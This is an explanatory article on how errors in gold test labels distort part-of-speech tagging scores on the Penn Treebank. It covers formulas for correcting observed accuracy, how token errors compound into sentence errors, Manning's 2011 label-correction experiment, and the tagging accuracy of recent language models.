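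*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) covers systems that choose which sense of a word a sentence uses. Successive corrections to the test labels raised the scores of leading language models by ten points. Older systems, trained on the field's standard corpus, gained barely one point from the paper's own corrections alone. The two figures don't cover exactly the same corrections, but this account predicts such a contrast if the language models had been right in many places where the gold labels were wrong and the older systems had repeated the errors.

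Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, measured more directly how often models copy gold errors. They collected the answers of 114 models to seven benchmarks and looked for items on which stronger models matched the gold answer less often than weaker ones, a sign that the gold answer is wrong. Some of the models were reward models, which rate answers by how good people would find them. On benchmarks that ask which answer is better, the reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B matched 78% of the wrong gold answers that this search found, while other reward models matched 38%.

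This share is (1 − u)p in the model. If it is 78%, u can be at most 22%, so the wrong answers raise Skywork's score. If it is 38%, u can be as high as 62%, and at that value the wrong answers would lower the score. Land and Bikel suggest that Skywork's training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that its builders tuned it too closely to them, but we can't tell which from the answers alone. Their search also misses gold errors that strong models share, so 38% may be too low for gold errors as a whole.

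### Correcting a score

If a system's errors are independent of the gold errors, a researcher can calculate true accuracy from K and C. Independence means that u and t are equal, and both then equal x. Substituting x for them in the equation for K gives:

x = (K − Cp)/(1 − C − Cp)

With only two possible labels, two wrong labels must be the same, so p is 1 and the formula becomes (K − C)/(1 − 2C). Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, assumed independence and a known rate of labelling error to calculate how many items with unreliable labels are as useful as one item whose label is certain. For realistic error rates the number can be surprisingly low, which makes a large, cheap test set attractive.

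The formula greatly overestimates true accuracy when the system has learned the gold errors. The invented tagger with an observed accuracy of 96.7% has a true accuracy of 97.0%, but the formula gives 99.7%. For any observed accuracy above 1 − C, it gives more than 100%. If the gold error rate in the test sections is 3%, the eight taggers that scored above 97% can't have made their errors independently of the treebank.

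Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, treat a closely related problem, in which a language model judges whether each answer is correct. They use two rates: q₁, the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and q₀, the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. A judge that rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of incorrect ones gives too high a score to any system whose true accuracy is below 75%, and too low a score to any system above it. If both rates are known, the corrected score is:

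x = (K + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Lee and colleagues estimate the two rates by having people mark a sample of the answers the judge marked. The same correction could work for tagging, since comparison with gold labels is also an imperfect judge. For the invented tagger, this comparison counts 1.5% of correct tags as wrong and 41% of wrong tags as correct. But these rates depend on which gold errors the tagger repeats, so researchers would have to estimate them again for each tagger. The sample must also be large, because published taggers often differ by only tenths of a percentage point. In one example with an observed score of 30%, about 200 human-marked answers are needed for a confidence interval less than ten percentage points wide.

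Without independence or a human-marked sample, researchers can only calculate a range, as Padró and Màrquez did. Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, finds the narrowest possible ranges for medical tests, which researchers evaluate against another test rather than patients' true condition. One example is a rapid COVID-19 test that missed 15.4% of the infections detected by PCR, the reference laboratory test. If PCR detects 90% of infections and never gives a false positive, these misses are 13.9% of all infections. The rapid test may also have missed all of the 10% that PCR missed, which gives an upper limit of 23.9%. Few people tested positive on the rapid test and negative on PCR, so the rapid test can't have caught many of that 10%, and the lower limit is 20%, well above the published 15.4%.

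Obradović also formalises the "tendency to wrongly agree", an assumption that medical researchers had made loosely. Under this assumption, when the reference test is wrong, the new test is more likely than not to make the same error. This is plausible when both tests use the same kind of sample, such as a nasal swab. With two possible results, the assumption means that u is below one half, which is exactly when observed accuracy is too high.

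Language models create a similar problem when they supply the reference labels. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) points out that models share training texts and methods, so their errors can coincide to any degree. Adding more models to a panel doesn't make it safe to assume that their errors are independent, and the paper uses outside checks of the models' accuracy to narrow the range. *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification* (Su, 2024) reviews the wider literature and finds much more work on training with unreliable labels than on testing with them. One comparison in the review found that accuracy estimates that assume independent labellers become less reliable as the labellers' errors become more dependent.

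### Limits of the model

Padró and Màrquez applied the model only to ambiguous words, because both taggers and annotators behave differently on the rest. The equations hold for any set of tokens, provided that all four quantities come from the same set. But Padró and Màrquez used the Penn estimate of C, which covers all words. They note that the true rate for ambiguous words is probably higher. Their tagger's 93% accuracy on ambiguous words corresponded to about 97% on all words. If the tagger's mismatches and the gold errors both fell only on ambiguous words, C for those words would be about 7% rather than 3%, and the possible range of true accuracy would be 86–100% instead of 90–96%.

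The model also requires each token to have one correct tag. Padró and Màrquez acknowledge that linguists had disputed this, but rely on a 1997 experiment that found a correct analysis does exist. The guidelines allow two tags for "publishing" in "the Dutch publishing group", so the value of C depends on which tag a reviewer chooses as correct. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman would leave such items out of a test set, because current theory can't determine their labels.

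Measuring u and p requires relabelling some of the text, including some of the tokens where the tagger and the treebank match. For the invented tagger, a reviewer who checked all 3,255 mismatches perfectly would find the 1,500 correct tags and raise the score from 96.7% to 98.2%. True accuracy is only 97.0%, because the matches include 1,200 errors that the tagger shares with the treebank. These are only about 1.2% of the matches, so a random sample of 1,000 matches would contain about 12, give or take 7, which leaves true accuracy uncertain by about 0.7 points in either direction.

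## From token errors to sentence errors

One wrong gold label can cause a tagger's whole sentence to be scored as wrong, and longer sentences are more likely to contain a wrong label. A gold error rate that seems tolerable per token can therefore affect more than half of the sentences in newspaper text.

### The compounding rule

Let e be a tagger's mismatch rate, the share of tokens on which its label differs from the gold label. Suppose that every token carries the same risk, and that a mismatch on one token makes a mismatch on another neither more nor less likely. The tagger then matches the first token of a sentence with probability 1 − e and the first two with probability (1 − e)². The probability that it matches all n tokens is:

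S = (1 − e)ⁿ

At a mismatch rate of 3%, S is 78% for an 8-token sentence, such as "No, it wasn't Black Monday", and 67% for a 13-token sentence, such as the Vinken sentence.

With the gold error rate C in place of e, the same formula gives the share of sentences that have no gold errors. The table shows the remainder, the share with at least one:

| Gold error rate per token | 10 tokens | 24 tokens | 40 tokens |
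|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 11.3% | 18.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 21.4% | 33.1% |
| 3% | 26.3% | 51.9% | 70.4% |

If 3% of the gold labels in the *Wall Street Journal* text are wrong, 52% of sentences of average length (24 tokens) contain a gold error, so a perfect tagger would have a sentence accuracy of 48%. Reducing the gold error rate to 1% would raise its sentence accuracy to 79%.

The average number of errors per sentence, n times e, is simpler to calculate, but it doesn't measure the share of sentences that contain an error. Manning and Schütze (1999), in *Foundations of Statistical Natural Language Processing*, warn that 96% token accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because newspaper sentences average over twenty words and so contain over one tagging error on average. At 23.7 tokens per sentence, the average in the *Wall Street Journal* test sections, the expected number of errors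 is 0.95. Because some sentences contain several errors, the rule still predicts that 38% contain none.

### The invented tagger, sentence by sentence

In the invented example from the accuracy model, the gold error rate was 3%. The tagger had an observed accuracy of 96.745% and a true accuracy of 97.045%, so its score was too low by only 0.3 percentage points. For sentences of 24 tokens, the rule gives an observed sentence accuracy of 45.2%, but the tagger gets every tag right in 48.7% of sentences, so the sentence score is too low by about 3.5 points.

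Even this larger figure hides most of the damage, because the sentences that the tagger fully matches are often not the ones it tags correctly. For a sentence to be both, the gold label and the tagger's label must be right on all 24 tokens. Both are right on 95.545% of tokens, which compounds to only 33.5% of sentences:

| Result | Share of tokens | Share of 24-token sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and scored as a success | 95.5% | 33.5% |
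| Correct but scored as a failure | 1.5% | 15.2% |
| Wrong but scored as a success | 1.2% | 11.7% |
| Wrong and scored as a failure | 1.8% | 39.6% |

The scoring program scores 2.7% of tokens incorrectly, but 27% of sentences. Most of the sentence scoring errors cancel out in the total, so the observed sentence accuracy is close to the true one. The scores are much less reliable for picking out correctly tagged sentences, because about a quarter of the sentences scored as correct contain an error that the tagger shares with the treebank.

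Compounding also widens the range of possible true values. A tagger with an observed accuracy of 97.24% on a test set with 3% gold errors has a true accuracy between 94.2% and 99.8%. At 23.7 tokens per sentence, it could tag from 24% to 94% of sentences without an error.

### Checking the rule on *Wall Street Journal* scores

These calculations assume that errors are independent and that all sentences have the same length. We can use published scores to check how much these assumptions matter, at least for mismatches. *Feature-Rich Part-of-Speech Tagging with a Cyclic Dependency Network*, by Toutanova, Klein and colleagues, reports token and sentence accuracy for an early version of the Stanford tagger. Its test sections, 22 to 24, contain 129,654 tokens in 5,462 sentences.

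Yasunaga, Kasai and Radev (2017), in *Robust Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging via Adversarial Training*, tested a neural tagger on the same sections. They trained one version in the ordinary way and another partly on inputs that they had altered slightly to mislead it, a method called adversarial training. The table compares the sentence accuracy of these taggers, and of a later version of the Stanford tagger, with the rule's prediction at 23.7 tokens per sentence:

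| Tagger | Token accuracy | Predicted sentence accuracy | Observed sentence accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2003 | 97.24% | 51.5% | 56.34% |
| Stanford, 2011 | 97.32% | 52.5% | 56.92% |
| Neural, ordinary training | 97.53% | 55.2% | 59.08% |
| Neural, adversarial training | 97.57% | 55.8% | 59.61% |

The rule is roughly right, but all four taggers score 4 to 5 points higher than it predicts because their mismatches fall in fewer sentences. For example, the rule predicts that the 2003 tagger's mismatches, about 3,580 in total, would fall in about 2,650 sentences, but they fell in about 2,380.

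Differences in difficulty raise sentence accuracy only when they are between sentences, so the many easy tokens within each sentence do not explain the gap. Suppose a tagger never fails on half of the tokens in a 24-token sentence and fails on 6% of the others. Its average mismatch rate is still 3%, but its chance of matching the whole sentence is 0.94¹², or 47.6%, slightly less than the 48.1% it would have if every token had the same 3% risk.

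### Sentences of different lengths

Sentences differ most obviously in length. At a mismatch rate of 3%, a tagger matches every token of a 10-token sentence with probability 73.7% and every token of a 38-token sentence with probability 31.4%. The average is 52.6%, compared with 48.1% for two sentences of 24 tokens, the same average length. The average is higher because (1 − e)ⁿ falls steeply at first as n grows and then levels off. For any curve of this shape, the average of the values is at least as high as the value at the average (Jensen's inequality).

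The effect is easiest to see in a very poor tagger. While developing their tagger, Toutanova and colleagues tried a stripped-down version that matched only 60.16% of tokens in sections 19 to 21. Sentences there average 23.8 tokens, and at that length the rule predicts that the tagger would fully match about five sentences in a million. It fully matched about 90 of the 5,527 sentences, or 1.63%. Very short sentences probably explain the difference, since even a tagger this poor has a 22% chance of matching all the tokens in a three-token sentence.

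A better version gives a rough estimate of how much sentence length matters for good taggers. It used each word and its spelling but not the neighbouring words or tags, so one mistake could not cause another. It matched 93.69% of tokens and 26.74% of sentences, compared with the 21.1% of sentences that the rule predicts. If differences in sentence length explain the whole gap, their standard deviation is 10 to 12 tokens, depending on the shape of the distribution.

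The best tagger in the same experiments matched 97.15% of tokens. With that spread of lengths and independent mismatches, it would match about 53% of sentences. The rule predicts 50.2% from average length alone, and the tagger actually matched 55.31%, so the spread of lengths explains about half of the gap between those two figures. It explains less if the simpler tagger's mismatches also clustered, for example because some sentences contain more difficult words than others.

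### Errors that cluster

The other half of the gap suggests that mismatches cluster, so that a sentence with one mismatch is more likely than other sentences of its length to have another. A tagger can itself cause such clusters when it uses its tag for one word to choose the tag for the next. Comparing two taggers built by Toutanova and colleagues shows this effect, because both matched 96.57% of tokens in the development sections. One used the tags of the neighbouring words, and the other used the neighbouring words but not their tags.

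The tagger that used neighbouring tags matched 49.50% of sentences, and the other matched 48.27%. Both had about 4,520 mismatches, but the first tagger's were in about 70 fewer sentences. One would expect this if its mistakes sometimes spread to the next word, although the two taggers may also have failed on different kinds of words.

Unfamiliar words may also cause errors to cluster, though there is little sign of this in English. The ordinary neural tagger of Yasunaga and colleagues matched the labels of only 92.25% of English words that did not occur in its training text. For the words immediately before and after them, the figure was 97.76%, slightly above the tagger's average of 97.53%. In French, the tagger did worse on the neighbouring words, matching 95.08% against an average of 96.48%.

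The beta-binomial model extends the compounding rule to clustered errors. It gives each sentence its own error rate, drawn from a beta distribution over the numbers between 0 and 1. The mean of the distribution is the overall token error rate e, and the correlation ρ between errors in the same sentence determines how widely the rates vary. If one token is wrong, the chance that any other given token in that sentence is wrong rises from e to e + ρ(1 − e). For example, if e is 3% and ρ is 0.02, the chance rises to 4.9%.

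To calculate the share of sentences without errors, let a = e(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − e)(1 − ρ)/ρ. The probability that all n tokens are right is then:

S = b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + n − 1)/(a + b + n − 1)

Each factor is the chance that the next token is right when all the earlier ones were. In the example, a is 1.47 and b is 47.53, so the chance is 97% for the first token and rises to 98% by the 24th, because a run of correct labels makes it more likely that the sentence is an easy one. The product is 55%, so 45% of sentences contain a gold error instead of 52%. Stronger correlations reduce the share further:

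| Correlation within sentences | Sentences with at least one gold error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 51.9% |
| 0.01 | 48.1% |
| 0.02 | 45.0% |
| 0.05 | 38.1% |
| 0.10 | 30.6% |

Every row has 72 gold errors per 100 sentences. A correlation between 0.005 and 0.01 is enough to explain what sentence length does not explain about the best tagger's mismatches in the development sections.

Gold errors could cluster more or less than mismatches do. They may cluster because a single misunderstanding can produce two wrong labels. Padró and Màrquez found two versions of "chief executive officer" in which "chief" and "executive" swap their noun and adjective tags. If either version is right, the other contains two adjacent gold errors. Annotators' habits also persist through whole articles, so an annotator who tagged one "about" questionably may have made similar choices elsewhere in the sentence.

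### Word and sentence errors in speech

Speech research also reports error rates for both words and sentences, so it can serve as a comparison. *Automatic Assessment of Oral Reading Accuracy for Reading Diagnostics* (2023) covers people reading aloud sentences that average 9 words. The readers got 2.82% of 13,149 words wrong and made at least one error in 19.04% of 1,455 sentences. The compounding rule predicts 22.8% for sentences, an error about as large as its error for taggers.

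The rule predicts far too many sentence errors for some of the speech recognisers in the same study. The recogniser with the lowest error rates had a word error rate of 4.5%, from which the rule predicts errors in 34% of sentences. It made errors in only 14.8% of sentences, with an average of nearly three errors in each of those. Another recogniser, scored against a different reference text, had a word error rate of 5.0%, from which the rule predicts errors in 37% of sentences. The actual figure was 26.8%.

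Part of the difference arises because word error rate counts every word that a recogniser substitutes, leaves out or inserts, so one misheard stretch of speech can count as several errors. A tagger labels a fixed list of tokens, so its sentence errors stay closer to the rule. But the two recognisers show that word error rate alone can be a poor guide to how many sentences contain errors.

Errors can also be related across sentences. *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap* (2019) points out that speech recognition errors can be strongly correlated between recordings of the same speaker or of similar sentences. Researchers often estimate the uncertainty of a score with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test items and recomputes the score. If they resample related sentences one at a time, the confidence intervals are usually too narrow. The paper proposes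 resampling related sentences together as a block. In a treebank, each article would be a natural block, since its sentences share a subject and usually an annotator.

### Taggers above the ceiling

If 3% of gold labels were wrong and the errors were independent, a perfect tagger would match every label in 48.5% of the test sentences. With the spread of sentence lengths estimated above, that figure rises to about 51%. Yet all four taggers in the earlier table have a sentence accuracy above 56%, and the best reaches 59.61%. A tagger can match a sentence that contains a gold error only by making the same error, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong.

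The gold errors may be clustered. In sentences of 24 tokens, a correlation of 0.04 would leave 60% of sentences free of gold errors, which is enough to allow for the best tagger's sentence accuracy. But clustering can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't change the number of gold errors. If 3% of gold labels are wrong, the best tagger, with a token accuracy of 97.57%, must have repeated gold errors on at least 0.57% of tokens.

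Repeated errors of this kind account for most of the excess. When token accuracy rises from 97% to 97.57%, the rule's predicted sentence accuracy rises from 48.5% to 55.8%. The remaining 3.8 points are the gap between predicted and observed accuracy, which all these taggers show because sentences differ in length and mismatches cluster.

The gold error rate may also be below 3%, but it would have to be much lower if the taggers repeated no gold errors. Every gold error would then cause a mismatch, and so would every mistake a tagger made on a correctly labelled token. The best tagger's mismatch rate is 2.43%, so if it made such mistakes on 1.5% of all tokens, for example, only about 0.9% of gold labels could be wrong.

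The Penn team's estimate may no longer hold for these sections, because some of the tags have changed. Toutanova and colleagues found that the tags in the treebank's parsed files differ slightly from those in its tagged files, because someone had changed hundreds of adverb, particle and preposition tags to make them more consistent. Their data came from the parsed files, which have the improved tags. But these changes affect less than 0.1% of the nearly 1.2 million tokens in the data, far too few to explain the taggers' scores.

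To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to relabel a random sample of whole sentences, including tokens on which the tagger and the treebank agree. They could then estimate the error rate of the gold labels, how much the errors cluster in particular sentences, and how many of them the tagger repeats.

A sample of 500 sentences would contain about 12,000 tokens, with about 360 gold errors at a 3% error rate or 120 at 1%. A sample of this size would estimate the share of sentences with a gold error to within about 4.5 points, enough to distinguish 52% from 45%. The sentences should come from many articles, because those from the same article may reflect the same annotator's habits.

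### What a point of token accuracy is worth

The compounding rule also shows how strongly sentence accuracy responds to a small change in token accuracy. Its slope is:

n(1 − e)ⁿ⁻¹

The 2011 Stanford tagger has a mismatch rate of 2.68%, and sentences average 23.7 tokens, so one more point of token accuracy should add about 13 points of sentence accuracy, and a tenth of a point should add about 1.3. The gain per point is larger for better taggers, because an extra match is more likely to complete a sentence when fewer other mismatches remain. It approaches 23.7 points as a tagger gets close to matching every token.

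Actual gains have been somewhat smaller. From the 2003 Stanford tagger to the best neural tagger, token accuracy rose by 0.33 points and sentence accuracy by 3.27 points, about ten times as much. Long sentences and clustered mismatches both reduce the gain, because a sentence with several mismatches still counts as wrong after one is removed.

Toutanova and colleagues liked sentence accuracy partly because it spreads taggers over a wider range. Between their context-free tagger and their best one, token accuracy in the development sections rose from 93.69% to 97.15%, while sentence accuracy rose from 26.74% to 55.31%. But the wider range doesn't make it easier to tell two good taggers apart, because chance variation grows by roughly the same factor as the differences between taggers. With 5,462 test sentences, the standard error, a measure of how much a score varies from sample to sample,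 is about 0.05 points for token accuracy and about 0.7 points for a sentence accuracy of 56%.

The tagging that maximises expected token accuracy can also differ from the one that maximises expected sentence accuracy. Suppose a tagger assigns probabilities to three taggings of a two-word phrase: 40% to noun–verb, 30% to adjective–noun and 30% to adjective–verb. Noun–verb is the most likely to be entirely correct. But the first word has a 60% probability of being an adjective and the second has a 70% probability of being a verb, so adjective–verb gives the highest expected token accuracy.

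The same choice arises in speech recognition. Recognisers usually pick the word sequence most likely to be entirely right, although researchers score them by word errors. Schlüter, Nussbaum-Thom and Ney note that recognisers designed to minimise word errors often make the same decisions, especially when error rates are low. If the same is true of tagging, this choice should matter little for taggers that match 97% of tokens.

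A sentence with a mismatched tag may still be useful to a parser. Yasunaga and colleagues gave the Stanford Parser tags from their best tagger and then the gold tags for the same text. The parser attached 89.35% of words to the right place with the right grammatical label when it used the tagger's output, and 90.63% when it used the gold tags. About 40% of the sentences had at least one mismatched tag, yet replacing all the mismatched tags improved the parser's score by only 1.3 points. Some of that improvement may reflect shared mistakes, because the project that supplied the gold tags also produced the annotations used to train and score the parser.

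## What correcting the Penn Treebank did to the scores

In *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%* (2011), Christopher Manning, one of the developers of the Stanford tagger, tested how much the treebank's labels limit tagging scores. He sorted a sample of the tagger's errors by cause, then used rules to correct the treebank and retrained the tagger.

### One hundred errors

Manning took 100 of the tagger's mismatches from the development data and divided them into seven classes:

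| Cause of the mismatch | Share |
|---|---|
| The word occurs in the training text, but never with the tag it needs here | 4.5% |
| The word does not occur in the training text | 4.5% |
| A tagger could plausibly have got it right from the context | 16.0% |
| The right tag depends on difficult syntax, meaning or earlier sentences | 19.5% |
| The right tag is unclear | 12.0% |
| The treebank is inconsistent or has no standard for the case | 28.0% |
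| The gold label is wrong | 15.5% |

The half percentages suggest that he split some errors between two classes.

In "Our market got hit a lot harder on Monday", the gold tag for "hit" is base form (VB) but should be past participle (VBN). The treebank also tags decades such as "'30s" inconsistently, sometimes as numbers and sometimes as plural nouns. In other cases the correct tag is unclear. For example, "discontinued" in "discontinued operations" could be an adjective or a participle, and the tests in the tagging guidelines don't resolve it.

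Label problems account for 55.5% of the sampled disagreements. The tagger disagreed with the gold label on 2.72% of the development tokens. If the sample is typical, it disagreed with a wrong label on about 0.4% of all tokens, an inconsistent one on about 0.8% and an unclear one on about 0.3%. The figure for wrong labels is far below the Penn team's estimate of 3%, but it leaves out every gold error that the tagger repeated.

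Only 25% of the sampled errors came from gaps in vocabulary or were ones a better tagger could plausibly avoid. Avoiding all of them would raise the tagger's token accuracy on the final test sections from 97.32% to about 98.0%. Manning concluded that better learning methods could add little accuracy and that better labels could add more.

### Correcting tags from the parse trees

A sentence's parse tree often shows which tag is right. Manning wrote a couple of hundred rules that search the trees for tags that don't fit their position and replace them. He developed the rules on the training sections, checked them on the development sections, and then applied them to the test sections without looking at those sections first.

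Many of the errors confuse the past tense (VBD) with the past participle (VBN), a pattern that Blaheta had also found. The tree separates them by what the verb's phrase attaches to. Take "hit" in three phrases:

- In "the crash hit the market", the verb phrase attaches directly to a clause with a subject, and there is no auxiliary verb. The tag should be VBD.
- In "the crash has hit the market", the verb phrase with "hit" sits inside another verb phrase that begins with "has". The tag should be VBN.
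- In "a company hit hard by the crash", the verb phrase attaches to a noun phrase and describes the company. The tag should again be VBN.

A rule finds a verb with one of these tags, checks the structure around it in the parse tree, and changes the tag if the two conflict. If the tree is wrong, the rule can replace a correct tag with a wrong one.

Some errors in the gold tags don't affect the parse tree. The treebank usually gives a simple noun phrase no internal structure, so "the Dutch publishing group" has the same tree whether "Dutch" is a proper noun or an adjective. Rules that infer tags from the tree can't correct that label or decide whether "discontinued" is an adjective or a participle.

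### Four combinations of old and new labels

Manning trained one version of the tagger on the original training sections and another on the corrected ones, and scored each against both the original and the corrected development labels. The last column below converts token accuracy into approximate counts for the 131,768 development tokens.

| Labels corrected | Token accuracy | Sentence accuracy | Mismatches |
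|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.28% | 56.79% | 3,580 |
| Development data only | 97.38% | 57.95% | 3,450 |
| Training data only | 97.21% | 55.87% | 3,680 |
| Both | 97.75% | 62.66% | 2,960 |

Correcting only the training data lowered token accuracy by 0.07 points when measured against the original development labels. The tagger had learned some of the treebank's errors and annotation habits from the original training text, and repeating them often matched the original development labels. After training on corrected text, the tagger more often produced the corrected tag, which was scored as an error under the original labels. Measured against the corrected labels, the same retraining raised token accuracy by 0.37 points, from 97.38% to 97.75%.

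The table also shows roughly how many of the old labels the tagger had learned to repeat. The retrained tagger scores 0.54 points higher against the corrected labels than against the original ones. Only changed labels can produce that difference, so the rules must have changed at least 0.54% of the development labels, or about 710. The tagger trained on the original labels matched the new label on only about 130 more of the changed tokens than it matched the old one. If the rules changed 710 labels, it repeated the old label on up to 290 of them.

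On the development sections, correcting both parts removed about 620 mismatches, a sixth of the total. Token accuracy rose by 0.47 points and sentence accuracy by 5.9, close to the 6.0 that the sensitivity formula predicts. On the final test sections, the same corrections raised token accuracy by 0.35 points and sentence accuracy by 4.9. A smaller gain was to be expected there, because Manning had used the development sections to check his rules. Most of the improvement still carried over to the final test sections, which he had not used in writing the rules.

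### What the gain measures

The error analysis is less certain than the experiment because it used a sample of only 100. With sampling error alone, the share of wrong gold labels could be anywhere from about 9% to 24%, and the share of all label problems from about 46% to 65%, so it is uncertain whether label problems account for most of the mismatches.

One person also did all the sorting, and he had helped to build the tagger. Another linguist might have called some of the inconsistent labels wrong, or decided that some unclear cases had a right answer. Blaheta had earlier found the treebank definitely wrong in 18% of mismatches in phrase labels, which gives the sorting some support, but that count involved a different kind of label and a different program.

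The experiment doesn't depend on the sorting, but its gain combines two effects. Some rules replace wrong tags with right ones, while others impose a single tag where the treebank varied and no tag is clearly right. Suppose annotators had tagged decades as numbers half the time and as plural nouns the other half. A rule that made them all numbers, or all plural nouns, would let a tagger match every one. Either rule would raise the score because the labels would be easier to predict.

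Manning acknowledges that some words may not fit any of a small number of categories ("worth" is a well-known case), and that conventions for them can make tagging more consistent but lack a strong linguistic basis. The gain of 0.47 points shows that part of the apparent limit near 97% came from the labels. Because some labels rest on such conventions, the gain is not an estimate of the gold error rate, nor does it show that the tagger became that much better at analyzing grammar.

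### Whether to correct a benchmark

The same table also supports the case for keeping a benchmark fixed. Correcting the development labels raised the score by 0.10 points with no change to the tagger, while the 2003 and 2011 versions of the Stanford tagger differ by 0.08 points on the final test sections. If one group scored its tagger on the old labels and another on the new, a reader could mistake the change of labels for progress. Tagging had a similar problem before about 2002, when researchers divided the *Wall Street Journal* text in various ways, according to ACL's *POS Tagging (State of the art)*.

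If everyone moves to new labels, older taggers need new scores too, and some of them no longer run. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, tried nine taggers published between 2000 and 2018, and three failed to compile or run without substantial errors. Nobody can retrain a broken tagger on corrected data, but its developers could still rescore it on corrected test labels if they had saved its output.

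Tagger builders who correct a test set may favor conventions that their own systems find easy, even without meaning to. Manning applied his rules to the test sections without looking at those sections first, which prevents fitting the rules to particular test sentences but doesn't remove this risk.

The case for correcting the labels is that keeping the original ones makes scores comparable but doesn't make them a good measure of correct tagging. A developer who relied on the original labels would have rejected the retrained tagger, although it matched the corrected labels more often. The problem gets worse over years of work on the same test, because researchers keep the changes that raise the score, including those that only help a tagger match the treebank's mistakes.

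Gorman and Bedrick worry about the same kind of overfitting, but they propose dividing the text at random many times instead of always using the same sections. The Stanford tagger was significantly better than LAPOS, another 2011 tagger, on the usual test sections, but on only one of 20 random divisions. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, reply that random divisions also make systems look better than they are on new text.

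Neither kind of split corrects a label. Random splits may make repeated gold errors more common. Gorman and Bedrick split the text by sentence, so sentences from one article, which usually share an annotator's habits, can fall in both the training and test sets. A better compromise would be to freeze each corrected version under its own version number and publish scores on both the old and new labels for a time. Readers could then see how much of a gain came from the tagger.

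### Revised treebanks

Researchers have since revised the treebank, but no revision has simply replaced the old test. OntoNotes, a larger annotation project, re-annotated much of the *Wall Street Journal* text. One experienced annotator tagged all of the portion Gorman and Bedrick used, so that portion avoids the shifts between annotators that Ratnaparkhi found.

The Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes the treebank, published a revision of all 2,312 *Wall Street Journal* files in 2015. The revision brought the 584 files that OntoNotes had left out up to the same standard and made the changes in the rest more consistent. But Bies, Mott and Warner (2015) explain in *English News Text Treebank* that the team corrected tags only where other changes required it. The team knew that the original tags contained inconsistencies, but updating all of them was beyond the project's scope.

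The revision also changed how the text is split into tokens, for example at hyphens. It has about 1.20 million tokens, compared with 1.17 million in the version that Gorman and Bedrick used. Scores on the two versions are therefore not directly comparable, even where the tags agree.

### Later scores on the old test

Most taggers kept competing on the original labels. Gorman and Bedrick retrained six of them on the usual sections, and then on the corresponding part of OntoNotes:

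| Tagger | Treebank, token accuracy | Treebank, sentence accuracy | OntoNotes, token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TnT (2000) | 96.46% | 47.71% | 96.22% |
| Collins (2002) | 97.14% | 54.41% | 96.79% |
| LAPOS (2011) | 97.22% | 56.02% | 97.09% |
| Stanford (2011) | 97.35% | 57.10% | 97.14% |
| NLP4J (2016) | 97.42% | 57.56% | 97.42% |
| Flair (2018) | 97.74% | 61.11% | 97.90% |

Token accuracy on the Penn Treebank rose by 0.39 points in the seven years between the Stanford tagger and Flair, a neural tagger. Manning gained almost as much, 0.35 points, by correcting labels and retraining the tagger he already had.

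Some of the later progress is real. In the headline "Chicken Chains Ruffled By Loss of Customers", several taggers mistook capitalised words for proper nouns, and LAPOS got only the last two words right. Flair tagged the whole headline correctly. Flair's lead over TnT is also wider on OntoNotes (1.68 points) than on the treebank (1.28 points). Better labels could explain the wider lead, but OntoNotes also has fewer training sentences and leaves out much repetitive financial text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the labels.

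The highest score that NLP-progress' *Part-of-speech tagging* lists for the original test sections is 97.96%, by a neural tagger from 2018. *A Survey on Recent Advances in Sequence Labeling from Deep Learning Models* (2020) also lists it as the best. Its score is almost the 98.0% that, as calculated above, a 2011 tagger would have scored if it had made none of the errors Manning thought avoidable. We can't tell from the scores whether the 2018 tagger avoided those errors or improved partly by learning more of the treebank's labeling quirks.

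Szymański and Gorman (2020), in *Is the Best Better?*, question what such small differences mean. They estimated the probability that two taggers are practically equivalent, counting token accuracies within about 0.2 points as the same. It was over 80% for LAPOS and the Stanford tagger. They chose that margin to match earlier work, but recommend basing it on how much human annotators differ or how much error is acceptable in a later task. Penn annotators disagreed on 3.5% of words even when correcting a program's tags. With that margin, every tagger in the table would count as equivalent.

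### Language models as taggers

Large language models can tag text from written instructions, without training on a treebank, but their early scores were poor. In *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?* (2023), GPT-3.5 series models scored about 69% to 84% on the *Wall Street Journal* text, while taggers trained for the task scored about 97.7%.

Recent models do much better, at least on other texts. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (Tichý, Marklová and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 5,681 tokens from English letters written between 1690 and 1784. The best model matched about 97% of the gold labels, which used 139 different tags. CLAWS, an established tagging program, had matched 94.28% on the same letters. The gap was especially large on an irregularly spelled letter by a poor woman, where the best model scored 96.3% and CLAWS 77.38%.

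Programs trained on labelled text still lead in Arabic tagging. *Arabic Morphosyntactic Tagging and Dependency Parsing with Large Language Models* (2026) compares GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and other models with CAMeL Tools, a trained Arabic tagger. Adding ten tagged examples to the prompt, chosen for similarity to the test sentence, raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on complete sets of grammatical features by 46.5 points and Gemini 3's by 37.8. Both still scored below CAMeL Tools. Ten sentences can't teach a model much Arabic, so much of the gain probably came from learning the tagging scheme and its conventions.

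A language model's mismatches need to be interpreted with its training in mind, because a trained tagger has had thousands of examples of the treebank's arbitrary choices, while a model working from instructions may have had none. In *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval*, Coppola (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on 25 sentences from Universal Dependencies, a collection of treebanks in many languages. With a prompt only for tagging, the model matched the gold label on 91.1% of 202 tokens. Coppola found that in many of the mismatches, the model's tag was arguably correct and the gold label reflected a convention.

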